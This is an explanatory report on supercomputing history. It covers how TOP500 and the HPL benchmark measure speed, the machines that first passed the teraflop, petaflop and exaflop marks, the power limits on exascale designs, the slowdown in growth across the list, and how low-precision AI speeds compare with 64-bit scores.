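# The intervals between teraflop, petaflop and exaflop supercomputers

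## How supercomputer speed is measured, and the eleven years from teraflop to petaflop

Supercomputers are very large computers used mainly for scientific and engineering calculations. Their speed is usually measured in flop/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. A gigaflop/s is 10^9 operations per second, a teraflop/s is 10^12, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has published a list, now every June and November, of the 500 fastest machines with a result on a standard benchmark. The fastest machine on the list passed one teraflop/s in 1997, one petaflop/s in 2008 and one exaflop/s in 2022, so the first thousandfold increase took 11 years and the second took 14. How meaningful these intervals are depends first on what the benchmark measures.

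### The benchmark

TOP500 counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant decimal digits. Chips work much faster on shorter numbers, and makers of AI hardware usually quote those higher speeds. The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it is calculated on paper, as the number of additions and multiplications the hardware can complete per clock cycle times the clock rate. Rmax is the speed the machine reached on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a dense system of linear equations, meaning one in which nearly every equation involves every unknown.

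HPL fills a matrix with random numbers and then proceeds much as a pupil does with simultaneous equations. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others until the last equation has a single unknown, and then substitutes backwards. The technical name is LU factorization with partial pivoting; the pivoting reorders the equations along the way to avoid dividing by very small numbers. For n equations the elimination takes about (2/3)n^3 operations, and everything else takes a number of order n^2, which hardly matters when n is large. Nobody counts operations during the run. The score is simply

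speed ≈ (2/3)n^3 / time taken.

Whoever runs the test chooses n. A larger n gives a better score until the matrix no longer fits in memory, and TOP500 suggests using a matrix that fills about 80 percent of the memory.

ASCI Red was the first machine on the list above one teraflop/s. Its TOP500 entry for June 1997 gives n = 215,000, so the matrix has 46 billion entries and takes up about 370 gigabytes. Two thirds of 215,000 cubed is 6.6 × 10^15 operations, which would take about 6,200 seconds, or an hour and 43 minutes, at the machine's Rmax of 1.068 teraflop/s. On a problem of 53,400 equations, it reached only half that speed. Its theoretical maximum, or Rpeak, was 1.453 teraflop/s (7,264 processors, 200 million cycles a second, one operation per cycle), so its Rmax was 74 percent of that. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and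 Vazhkudai, 2020) gives 71 percent for Summit, an Oak Ridge machine that led the list two decades later.

The formula fixes the operation count in advance, so a shortcut that needed fewer operations would inflate the score. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore exclude Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications than the ordinary procedure. They also exclude solving the system in low precision and then refining the answer. As a result, the list tracks only hardware, and whatever scientists gained from better algorithms between 1997 and 2008 comes on top of the thousandfold increase.

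The TOP500 list ranks every machine by its speed on one rather artificial problem, the Linpack benchmark. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains why the list's editors chose it. They wanted measured results because some of the performance estimates in circulation were for machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. They also wanted a single test, since scores from different tests do not form one ranking. An important reason for choosing Linpack was that it had by far the most results on record in the early 1990s. The NAS Parallel Benchmarks were closer to real applications, but none of them had results for more than 40 percent of the systems. Linpack began as an appendix to a 1979 software manual, with timings for 23 computers so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take.

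HPL's main omission is memory speed. It uses each number it fetches from memory in many operations, so the processors seldom wait for data. Many scientific programs do only a few operations per number fetched, so memory speed limits how fast they run. Strohmaier and colleagues concede that HPL is very insensitive to memory performance and mainly tests the arithmetic of the processor cores and, after that, the network between them.

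For measuring intervals, though, the level of HPL scores matters less than whether their ratio to the speed of real programs changed over time. If useful programs always ran at half the HPL speed, they would reach every milestone about a year late and the intervals would stay the same. Strohmaier and colleagues compared HPL scores with the results of Gordon Bell Prize winners. The prize is awarded annually for high performance on real scientific applications. From 1993 to 2014, the winning programs ran on average at 50 percent of the HPL score of that year's fastest machine, or 45 percent excluding a few outliers. The winners' speeds grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, and the top HPL scores by a factor of 1.89. The prize figures are noisy because the winning program changes each year and often did not run on the fastest machine, but they give little sign that HPL exaggerated the growth.

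### ASCI Red

ASCI Red took its name from the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year US Department of Energy programme to design and maintain nuclear weapons by simulation instead of underground tests. Intel, Sandia National Laboratories and the department announced a $55 million contract for the machine in September 1995. Intel built it from Pentium Pro processors, which were also used in many workstations and servers of the time. In Intel's *One Trillion-Operations-Per-Second!* (1996), a company vice president argued that using commercial chips let the government draw on research that the commercial market had already paid for.

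ASCI Red first broke the record on 4 December 1996, according to TIME's *computing reaches record speed*, and tests a week later confirmed the result. Officials watched the second run at Intel's plant in Beaverton, Oregon. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* gives the speed as 1.06 teraflop/s, on 7,264 processors in 57 cabinets, with a quarter of the machine still to be added. The previous record, set by a Japanese Hitachi system, was 368 gigaflop/s. The run came a few weeks too late for the November 1996 TOP500 list, so ASCI Red first appeared in June 1997, in first place. By November 1997 it had 9,152 processors, and TOP500's *ASCI Red* lists its Rmax as 1.338 teraflop/s.

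Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* describes one of the early calculations, a model of a ballistic weapon hitting its target, divided into 100 million cells. The calculation was meant to show whether certain components would survive the shock for the fraction of a millisecond in which they had to work. Sandia also expected the programme to lead to machines of hundreds of teraflop/s by 2005, and in November of that year BlueGene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 280.6 teraflop/s.

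### Roadrunner

IBM built Roadrunner for Los Alamos National Laboratory, and weapons simulation was again a main purpose. It passed one petaflop/s on 26 May 2008 at IBM's plant in Poughkeepsie, New York. The laboratory's *The World's Fastest Computer* gives its best sustained speed as 1.026 petaflop/s. That is 75 percent of its Rpeak of 1.376 petaflop/s, almost the same efficiency as ASCI Red's.

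Roadrunner's design was new for a machine at the top of the list. Each node held two dual-core Opteron processors from AMD, of the sort used in ordinary clusters, and four PowerXCell 8i chips, a variant of the Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. The Cells worked as accelerators, chips that sit beside the main processor and do most of the arithmetic. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *First to Break the petaFLOPS Barrier* lists 6,120 Opterons with a combined peak of 44 teraflop/s and 12,240 Cells with 1.33 petaflop/s, about 97 percent of the machine's total peak.

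Roadrunner was more than twice as fast as BlueGene/L, which it displaced, but drew almost the same amount of power. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) lists Roadrunner at 2.345 megawatts and BlueGene/L at 2.329 megawatts. Los Alamos put the cost of all phases of the Roadrunner project at about $120 million, while domain-b's *Roadrunner runs away with top supercomputer spot, breaks petaflop barrier* (2008) gives $133 million. Either figure is more than twice the price of ASCI Red, without adjusting for inflation.

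Accelerators probably did not bring the milestone forward by much. Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge with Opteron processors and no accelerators, passed one petaflop/s later the same year.

### Earlier claimants

Other systems have a claim to the first petaflop/s. The Japanese research institute RIKEN announced a petaflop/s machine, MDGRAPE-3, in June 2006. Its chips compute the forces between atoms in molecular simulations. Folding@home, a project that spreads protein simulations over volunteers' home computers, reached a petaflop/s in September 2007. An earlier special-purpose machine, Grape-6, simulated black holes at 11.55 teraflop/s in 2001, when the top HPL score was 7.2 teraflop/s.

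The TOP500, whose stated main objective is to rank general-purpose systems in common use, does not count these systems. According to TOP500's *About*, any architecture qualifies if it can solve a dense set of linear equations in floating-point arithmetic. Hardware that computes only the forces between particles cannot do that. Home computers can, but HPL requires processors to keep exchanging data, so computers connected over the internet would spend most of their time waiting. The editors avoided tests that split into pieces that need not communicate, because a loosely connected collection of machines would score very well on them and still be useless for most large scientific calculations.

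The interval from ASCI Red's first run to MDGRAPE-3 is nine and a half years, but this compares a general-purpose machine with a special-purpose one. A fair comparison would also have to include special-purpose machines when dating the first teraflop machine.

### The interval and what drove it

The step from teraflop to petaflop took 11 years by TOP500 list date (June 1997 to June 2008) and about 11.5 years by the date of the first run at each speed (4 December 1996 to 26 May 2008). The figures differ because the next list came out six months after ASCI Red's run but only about three weeks after Roadrunner's.

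If speed multiplies by the same factor g every year, it grows by a factor of g^T in T years, so a thousandfold step means g = 1000^(1/T). For T = 11, g is 1.87, or growth of 87 percent a year. The doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln 1000, which is almost exactly a tenth of the interval, here 1.1 years or 13 months. A third way to date the step is to use the Gordon Bell winners. In Strohmaier and colleagues' table, the first winning program to exceed one teraflop/s, a simulation of turbulence, dates from 1999, and the first to exceed one petaflop/s dates from 2009.

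| How the step is dated | 1 teraflop/s | 1 petaflop/s | Interval | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 list | June 1997 | June 2008 | 11.0 years | 1.87 | 13 months |
| First HPL run | December 1996 | May 2008 | 11.5 years | 1.83 | 14 months |
| Gordon Bell Prize winner | 1999 | 2009 | 10 years | 2.00 | 12 months |

The spread in the table is about what one should expect, because records come in jumps. Sim and colleagues found that each new leader on the list had on average twice the score of the one before, and ASCI Red had nearly three times its predecessor's. A doubling equals about a year of growth. A contract signed a little earlier or later could easily have moved either milestone by several months, so a difference of half a year probably means little.

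The earlier step from one megaflop/s (a million operations per second) to one gigaflop/s took more than 20 years, a growth factor of at most 1.4 a year. Atlas, at the University of Manchester, ran at about one megaflop/s in 1962, the CDC 6600 ran at about three in 1964, and the Cray-2 passed one gigaflop/s in 1985. The next step, from the Cray-2 to ASCI Red, took about 12 years, so the intervals shortened before they lengthened. None of these early speeds is an HPL result from a TOP500 list, and those from the 1960s are nominal hardware rates, which overstate a machine's performance. The exact length of the first interval is therefore uncertain, but it was still much longer than the 11 years from teraflop to petaflop.

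Better chips account for only part of the growth in supercomputer speed between 1997 and 2008. Moore's law, the regular increase in the number of transistors on a chip, corresponds to growth of 1.59 times a year if taken as a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes almost 15 years. Strohmaier and colleagues found that performance on the list grew 1.91 times a year until 2008, in first place, in last place and on average. To explain the faster growth, they examined the new machines on each list, excluding those with accelerators or other unusual processors. Speed per processor socket (the slot on a circuit board that holds one processor chip) grew 1.45 times a year, somewhat less than Moore's law would suggest. The number of sockets per machine grew 1.29 times a year. The product of the two rates is 1.87, close to the growth rate of the whole list.

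Over 11 years, those rates compound to chips about 60 times as fast and machines with about 16 times as many of them. The two record holders reached their thousandfold increase with a different mix. Roadrunner had only two and a half times as many processor chips as ASCI Red (18,360 to 7,264), but each was on average about 380 times as fast. The chip count grew so little because ASCI Red was already enormous for its day, while Roadrunner's Cell processors raised its average speed per chip. Across the rest of the list, buyers kept pace largely by ordering bigger machines, and after 2008 the number of chips per machine grew much more slowly.

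## The fourteen years from petaflop to exaflop, and the slowdown across the list

If supercomputer speeds had kept growing at the pace of 1997 to 2008, the first exaflop/s would have come in 2019. Most forecasts from the years after Roadrunner were close to that date. Shalf, Dosanjh and Morrison (2011), in *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, projected the technology for 2018, and Watson (2011), in *Challenges of Exascale Computing*, hoped for an exaflop/s around 2020. The first exaflop/s came in 2022, and in the meantime the obstacle that worried engineers most was electricity.

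### The 20-megawatt target

In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, asked a working group whether ordinary progress in chips would make computers a thousand times as fast by 2015. The group's 2008 report, reprinted in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010), lists four obstacles: power, memory, the need to keep up to a billion threads of calculation busy at once, and breakdowns in a machine with so many parts. It calls power the most pervasive.

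The group's target was 20 megawatts for one exaflop/s. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the design of the machine that eventually reached the milestone, explains the figure. A supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted five years, or $20 million a year. A megawatt cost about $1 million a year, so above 20 megawatts the owner would pay more for electricity than for the computer.

Twenty megawatts divided by 10^18 operations per second is 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Roadrunner used about 2,300. Peter Kogge, who led the group, set out the energy budget in *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011). The circuits that carry out an operation used about 70 picojoules at the time of the study, and he expected them to use 5 to 10 within a decade, which would fit within the 20-picojoule limit. The problem was moving the data. Each operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces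 a third, so almost 200 bits have to travel to or from memory, often more than once. Kogge expected a conventional design to use 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation in total in 2015, or 1 to 10 gigawatts for an exaflop machine.

The group therefore sketched a machine from scratch. Its chips ran at half a volt, had 742 cores each and sat next to their memory. Reaching an exaflop/s would have taken 583 racks and 67 megawatts, and even that estimate assumed that most of the data programs needed would be close to the processor. A later study estimated the power at closer to 500 megawatts. Kogge concluded that a practical exaflop machine would not be feasible by 2015 and might not be for the foreseeable future.

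JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) was more hopeful. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, thought a machine with a peak of one exaflop/s using no more than 20 megawatts was likely in six to ten years (2019 to 2023), but warned that it would be short of memory. JASON saw no national security need for an exaflop/s by any particular date, and advised the Department of Energy to invest in memory and energy efficiency instead of aiming for a machine in 2020.

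### Aurora and Frontier

In 2015 the department ordered a machine called Aurora from Intel and Cray for Argonne National Laboratory, with a peak of 180 petaflop/s and delivery due in 2018. Intel then dropped the processor it was designing for Aurora, and in 2017 the department replaced the order with one for an exaflop machine, also called Aurora, due in 2021. Cancelling the original machine did not in itself delay the milestone, because it would have fallen well short of an exaflop/s. The new Aurora was supposed to be the first American exaflop machine, but its chips were late too, and it did not pass one exaflop/s until 2024.

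Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first to reach an exaflop. The TOP500 list of June 2022, announced on 30 May, records 1.102 exaflop/s on HPL, 65 percent of its Rpeak, at 21.1 megawatts. That is 19 picojoules per operation, just within the target that Kogge's group had found no way to meet. According to Campus Technology's *Not Lonely at the Top* (2022), Frontier has 9,408 nodes and gets its computing power primarily from GPUs. Each node combines one 64-core AMD processor with four AMD MI250X accelerators (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*).

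Counting processors and accelerators together, Frontier has about two and a half times as many chips as Roadrunner, and each is on average more than 400 times as fast. The step from ASCI Red to Roadrunner combined more chips and faster chips in nearly the same proportions. The two steps differ in power use. Kogge puts ASCI Red at 0.8 megawatts, so the record holder's power tripled between 1997 and 2008, then grew ninefold by 2022. The number of HPL operations per joule grew about 1.7 times a year over the earlier period and 1.4 times over the later one. At the later rate, a thousandfold speedup over Roadrunner with no increase in power would have taken about 20 years. The rest of the speedup came from using more power and spending more money. The Frontier contract was worth more than $600 million, about five times the cost of Roadrunner.

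JASON was right about memory. Frontier has about 10 petabytes, compared with 0.3 for the petaflop machine and 50 for the exascale target in JASON's comparison. Kogge's group had argued that memory should grow a thousandfold along with speed, but it grew about thirtyfold because, as *Frontier* explains, component costs did not fall nearly fast enough. The shortage has little effect on HPL results.

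Roadrunner's list and Frontier's are 14.0 years apart, as are the runs themselves, since both machines passed their marks in late May. Performance grew by a factor of 1.64 a year, doubling every 17 months. Kogge (2009) counted from the first workshop on petaflop computing, in 1994, and reckoned that the step from teraflop to petaflop took more than 14 years. If the exaflop step is counted from the DARPA group's first meetings in 2007, it took 15 years, so the two steps took about equally long from serious planning to working machine.

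### Earlier claims to the exaflop

Frontier was not the first computer to do 10^18 operations in a second. Three earlier results have some claim to the milestone.

| Result | Date | Speed (10^18 operations/s) | Arithmetic | Years since Roadrunner | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, genomics program | June 2018 | 1.88 | mostly 16-bit | 10.0 | 2.00 |
| Fugaku, HPL-AI | June 2020 | 1.42 | mostly low precision | 12.0 | 1.78 |
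| Sunway OceanLight, HPL (reported) | March 2021 | 1.05 | 64-bit | 12.8 | 1.71 |
| Frontier, HPL | May 2022 | 1.10 | 64-bit | 14.0 | 1.64 |

Summit's run compared genetic variations across large populations, which can be done with very low-precision numbers. It was about 15 times as fast as the 122 petaflop/s that TOP500 (2018) lists for Summit on HPL the same month. Most of that gap comes from circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, which chips in 2008 did not have. Roadrunner's Cell processors were only about twice as fast on 32-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones. The interval from Roadrunner to this run therefore combines ten years of growth with a one-off gain from lower precision.

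Fugaku, a Japanese machine at RIKEN, has a better case because HPL-AI produces an answer with 64-bit accuracy. But TOP500's rules exclude the lower-precision arithmetic that HPL-AI uses to reach that answer. Fulton reported in *Top500* (2020) that Fugaku reached 442 petaflop/s on HPL itself, less than half an exaflop/s.

China has the strongest claim to an earlier exaflop machine. Reports in 2021 described two Chinese exaflop machines, one of which, Sunway OceanLight, was said to have reached 1.05 exaflop/s on HPL that March. China submitted neither machine to the TOP500. According to Tom's Hardware, it stopped submitting its top systems around 2021, after the United States put several Chinese supercomputing organisations under trade restrictions. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that several exascale-class systems in China were still not on the list. OceanLight's reported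 result used the same test and arithmetic as the official results, so if the reports are right, the official interval is about 14 months too long.

Folding@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, provides a separate check on the interval. It reached one petaflop/s in September 2007 and one exaflop/s twelve and a half years later, in March 2020, in large part because people joined during the Covid-19 pandemic.

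### Smaller purchases, not slower chips

The slowdown is clearer further down the list, where a single purchase has little effect on the figures. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speed of the 500th machine grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008, but only 1.55 a year afterwards. The average speed of all 500 machines kept growing at the old rate until 2013, then slowed.

In Strohmaier and colleagues' sample of new machines without accelerators, speed per socket kept growing by a factor of 1.45 a year after 2008, but annual growth in the number of sockets per machine fell from a factor of 1.29 to 1.07. Annual growth in the speed of a whole machine, the product of the two, therefore fell from 1.87 to 1.55, which matches the slowdown of the 500th machine quite well. Over 11 years the old rate compounds to about 980-fold and the new one to about 124-fold, which they round to a thousandfold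 and a hundredfold. Nearly all of the difference comes from machine size, since the number of sockets only doubles in 11 years at the new rate.

Four years later, Strohmaier did attribute the slowdown to chips. In a talk reported by The Next Platform (2019), he blamed the end of Dennard scaling, a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If a manufacturer halves both the width and the voltage of its transistors, four times as many fit on a chip. Each switch takes an eighth of the energy, because switching energy is proportional to the capacitance, which halves, and to the square of the voltage, which falls to a quarter. The manufacturer can then double the clock speed, and the chip does eight times as much switching on the same power.

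This worked as long as voltages could fall. Very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage gets worse at low voltage, so voltages stopped falling at around one volt. After that, raising the clock speed made the chip hotter. JASON dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2004, and The Next Platform puts the breakdown between 2005 and 2007. Since then, manufacturers have used the extra transistors to add cores.

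Strohmaier thought that two kinds of buyer had reacted differently. Companies, which own most of the machines near the bottom of the list, watch the price of performance closely. When new machines no longer offered the usual improvement, companies put off buying or bought smaller ones. Government laboratories, which have fairly steady budgets, saved for an extra year or two until they could afford a machine of the size they wanted. By 2013 they could not extend the wait any further, partly because they also needed newer memory and networks. The average age of a system on the list had doubled from 7.6 months to more than 15.

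The two explanations are compatible if HPL overstated how much the new chips sped up other software. The chips could then have been the problem even though speed per socket, as measured by HPL, did not suffer. A program gains less from two cores at the old clock speed than from one core at twice that speed, unless its work divides very neatly between the cores. HPL's work does, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) noted that the benchmark uses multi-core processors very well. A company running its own software would have gained less from each new chip than the HPL figures suggest, and so would have had less reason to replace its machine with a larger one.

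Power probably also contributed to the slowdown. After Dennard scaling ended, more speed usually required more electricity. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, pointed out that a centre at the limit of its power supply has to enlarge the building, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere. The largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts to nearly 18 in the decade to 2017. Feldman saw no definitive cause of the slowdown, and without figures on what buyers paid, it is hard to say how much of it was due to power and how much to money.

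The dates don't quite fit the Dennard account, since clock speeds stalled up to four years before performance growth slowed at the 500th machine. The first quad-core chips may have sustained growth in between. In the six months to June 2008 they helped to lift the entry level of the list from 5.9 to 9.0 teraflop/s, and the list had its largest turnover up to then. The delay until 2013 in the slowdown at the top is easier to explain. A laboratory that waits six years instead of four has 50% more to spend on one machine, but if it then waits six years every time, the performance of its machines grows no faster than before. The Next Platform similarly argues that switching to accelerators, as many large centres did in those years, gives a boost only once.

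Fulton reports that in 2020 Strohmaier gave another reason for the break in 2013, a downturn in the world economy that made research institutions postpone replacements. This explanation is less convincing, because the world economy grew in 2013 and the list did not recover in the years that followed.

### Testing the hundredfold forecast

The hundredfold figure was partly a forecast, since Strohmaier and colleagues had only seven years of data after the break, but it proved about as accurate as could be expected from a simple extrapolation. By June 2019, when the eleven years ended, the 500th machine had gone from 9.0 teraflop/s to about one petaflop/s (110-fold). The total of all 500 had gone from 11.7 petaflop/s to the 1.56 exaflop/s reported in The Next Platform (2019) (133-fold), and the top score had gone from Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflop/s to Summit's 148.6 petaflop/s (145-fold).

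If the top score had kept growing after Summit at its average rate since 2008, it would have reached an exaflop/s in the autumn of 2023. Frontier got there more than a year earlier, with about seven times the score Summit had three years before. The record then took four years to double, reaching 2.198 exaflop/s with China's LineShine in June 2026. From Roadrunner to LineShine, the top score grew by an average factor of 1.53 a year, a rate at which a thousandfold increase takes 16 years. The 14-year interval between the official milestones is correct, but it ends just after an unusually large jump and so makes the trend look faster than it was.

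The total is steadier because it adds up 500 machines, and the 500th machine is steadier still. The table combines TOP500's 1993 figures with figures from later lists, the last of which come from ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

| Measure | Period | Start | End | Growth factor per year | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
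| Total of all 500 | June 1993 – June 2008 | 1.17 teraflop/s | 11.7 petaflop/s | 1.85 | 11 |
| Total of all 500 | June 2008 – Nov. 2013 | 11.7 petaflop/s | 250 petaflop/s | 1.76 | 12 |
| Total of all 500 | Nov. 2013 – Nov. 2026 | 250 petaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 1.40 | 21 |
| 500th machine | June 1993 – June 2008 | 0.42 gigaflop/s | 9.0 teraflop/s | 1.94 | 10 |
| 500th machine | June 2008 – June 2019 | 9.0 teraflop/s | 1.0 petaflop/s | 1.53 | 16 |
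| 500th machine | June 2019 – Nov. 2026 | 1.0 petaflop/s | 2.86 petaflop/s | 1.15 | 49 |

The total has grown 1.40 times a year for 13 years, which matches Strohmaier's 2020 estimate that a thousandfold increase takes about 20 years. The total still depends heavily on a few large machines. In the first half of 2026 it rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and LineShine alone accounted for more than half of the increase. The five machines above one exaflop/s make up 38 percent of the November total.

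Growth in the speed of the 500th machine has slowed a second time, to 15 percent a year since 2019. In 2019 Strohmaier expected the fading of Moore's law to slow the list again, and this could be the start of that slowdown. But the 500th machine's speed in 2019 may also have been too high a starting point. The Next Platform complained at the time that 237 of the 500 systems belonged to internet, cloud, hosting and similar companies, many of which did no scientific computing and had run HPL mainly to raise their country's count. Such entries raise the speed needed to get onto the list, so if companies have since lost interest in submitting them, the entry level would rise more slowly even if the technology kept improving at the same rate.

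Some Chinese machines are missing from the list, but adding two systems of one exaflop/s each would raise the November 2026 total by only about a tenth, and the annual growth factor since 2013 from 1.40 to 1.41.

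## Supercomputers and AI clusters since 2022

The record rose slowly after Frontier. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, took first place in November 2024. GIXtools' *El Capitan retains No. 1 supercomputer ranking* gives its score as 1.742 exaflop/s. The laboratory later repeated the run with about 3 percent more cores and reached 1.809 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025). In June 2026 LineShine, a new Chinese machine in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaflop/s. The record has doubled since Frontier, growing 19 percent a year.

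TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts LineShine's power use at 42.2 megawatts. That is also twice Frontier's in 2022, so both machines use about 19 picojoules per operation. El Capitan uses about 16. The latest record therefore came from a bigger machine, not a more efficient one. One likely reason is that US trade restrictions keep Chinese supercomputing centres from buying American chips. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, reports that all of LineShine's components are Chinese designs and that many also appear to be made in China.

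LineShine has no accelerators, only 45,360 LX2 processors with 304 cores each. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, gives the speed of one LX2 as 60.3 teraflop/s at 690 watts. The LX2 is much faster than ordinary processors because every core has built-in matrix instructions that let it do 128 operations per clock cycle (304 cores × 128 operations × 1.55 billion cycles a second = 60.3 teraflop/s). In most other leading machines, a GPU does this work, and data has to travel between it and the main processor. Lockwood thinks that avoiding this traffic helps LineShine on HPL, where it reaches 80 percent of its Rpeak, compared with 64 percent for El Capitan. In the list data of Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), the HPL problem has 37.6 million equations. Its matrix takes up about 11 petabytes, and the run must have lasted about four and a half hours.

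LineShine also leads on HPCG, a companion benchmark that depends much more on memory speed than HPL does. It scores 22 petaflop/s on HPCG, only 1 percent of its HPL score. Fugaku, which led the TOP500 in 2020, scores 16 petaflop/s on HPCG. On programs limited by memory, the best machine of 2026 is therefore less than 40 percent faster than one from six years earlier, although its HPL score is five times as high.

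### The November 2026 list

The next list, in November 2026, had the same ten machines at the top. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever by a wide margin. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up new hardware. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026) points to investment moving into "AI factories", while ServerNews describes the market as mature.

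The AI explanation could mean that laboratories cannot get chips, or that the chips go to companies that do not submit results. An outright shortage seems unlikely. ServerNews reports that the number of listed systems with accelerators rose from 275 to 291, so most of the 27 new systems must have them. But the fastest new system, South Korea's HANGANG at 342.6 petaflop/s, uses Nvidia's GH200, a chip from 2023. Laboratories may be getting accelerators later than AI companies, or paying more for them.

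China's withdrawal from the list cannot account for a drop in newcomers since June 2025, because China added no new machines on that month's list or the one before it. Its total number of systems did fall, from 63 to 46 in June 2025, according to TOP500, and to 18 in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

The decline began before 2026. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) found that the November 2025 list was the weakest for new machines since the publication started tracking them in June 2024. Growth across the list had slowed long before AI companies were buying on today's scale. AI demand has probably made the slowdown worse, but estimating by how much would require prices and delivery times, which the list does not include.

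The score needed for a place on the TOP500 list, set by the 500th machine, kept rising, with a 7 percent increase in six months. This is weak evidence of growth, although TOP500's organizers find it somewhat encouraging. When 27 machines enter the list and 27 drop out, last place goes to a machine that previously ranked about 473rd, so the threshold rises even if very little is being bought.

### Why precision changes the number

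The speeds that AI companies quote are higher mainly because shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement. A 64-bit number has 53 bits for its significant digits, and a number in the standard 16-bit format has 11. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every significant bit of one with every significant bit of the other, which makes 2,809 combinations for 64-bit numbers and 121 for 16-bit ones. A chip designer can therefore fit many more 16-bit multipliers into the same area. The shorter numbers also need a quarter of the memory and data traffic, and moving data was the main use of power in the exascale power studies. Neural networks work well despite the rounding errors. Chips with 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic reduce circuitry and data movement further, and some companies already advertise zettaflop systems on that basis.

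Scientific programs usually need more digits in the final answer, but not always at every step. The HPL-MxP benchmark (formerly HPL-AI) takes advantage of this by carrying out HPL's elimination in low precision, which gives a rough answer. It then substitutes that answer into the original equations in 64-bit arithmetic, calculates how far off each equation is, and reuses the low-precision factors to calculate a correction. It repeats the correction until the answer is as accurate as HPL's.

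The equation 3x = 1 shows how the errors shrink. If the low-precision step gives 0.3 as the reciprocal of 3, the first answer is x = 0.3. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.9, which is 0.1 too little, so the correction is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the new answer is 0.33. The next correction gives 0.333. Each round adds a correct digit, although the reciprocal stays at 0.3. With many equations, a round takes far fewer operations than the elimination, so nearly all the work is in low precision. The score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time, including the time for the corrections.

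| Machine | Main arithmetic chip | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | Intel GPU Max | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | LX2 (no accelerator) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| CHIE-4 | Nvidia B200 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

El Capitan's ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL speed was 9.6 before the laboratory remeasured its HPL score. LineShine ranks first on HPL and fourth on HPL-MxP. Jon Peddie Research takes its low ratio of 3.6 as a sign that it lacks dedicated low-precision hardware. According to Lockwood, LineShine does accelerate 16-bit arithmetic in hardware but doesn't support 8-bit numbers. A ratio of 3.6 is about what one would expect if four 16-bit numbers took the place of one 64-bit number. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, is at the other extreme,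 with 6 percent of LineShine's speed on HPL and 42 percent on HPL-MxP.

The rules of HPL-MxP are looser than those of HPL and did not specify how to treat different levels of low precision. As a result, the Japanese institute AIST took both sixth and tenth place with the same computer, ABCI 3.0, by running the benchmark once with 16-bit and once with 8-bit arithmetic (Lockwood, 2025, *SC'25 recap*).

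### Converting between the two speeds

Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the list, is one of the few AI company clusters with an HPL score, 561.2 petaflop/s. Its main chips are H100s, the Nvidia GPU that was standard for AI training in 2023 and 2024. The number of GPUs can be calculated from the core count in Eagle's TOP500 entry. The list counts each of the 132 computing units in an H100 as a core, so a server with eight H100s and 96 ordinary processor cores has 1,152. Eagle's 2,073,600 cores correspond to exactly 1,800 such servers, or 14,400 H100s.

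Nvidia gives the H100 a 16-bit peak of 989 teraflop/s, so Eagle's total is

14,400 × 989 teraflop/s ≈ 14.2 exaflop/s,

about 25 times its HPL score. Precision accounts for most of the gap, since the H100's 64-bit peak is 67 teraflop/s, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. The remaining factor of 1.7 is the difference between a theoretical maximum and a measured speed. In low precision, too, real programs fall well short of the peak. Meta reported using 38 to 43 percent of it when training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s.

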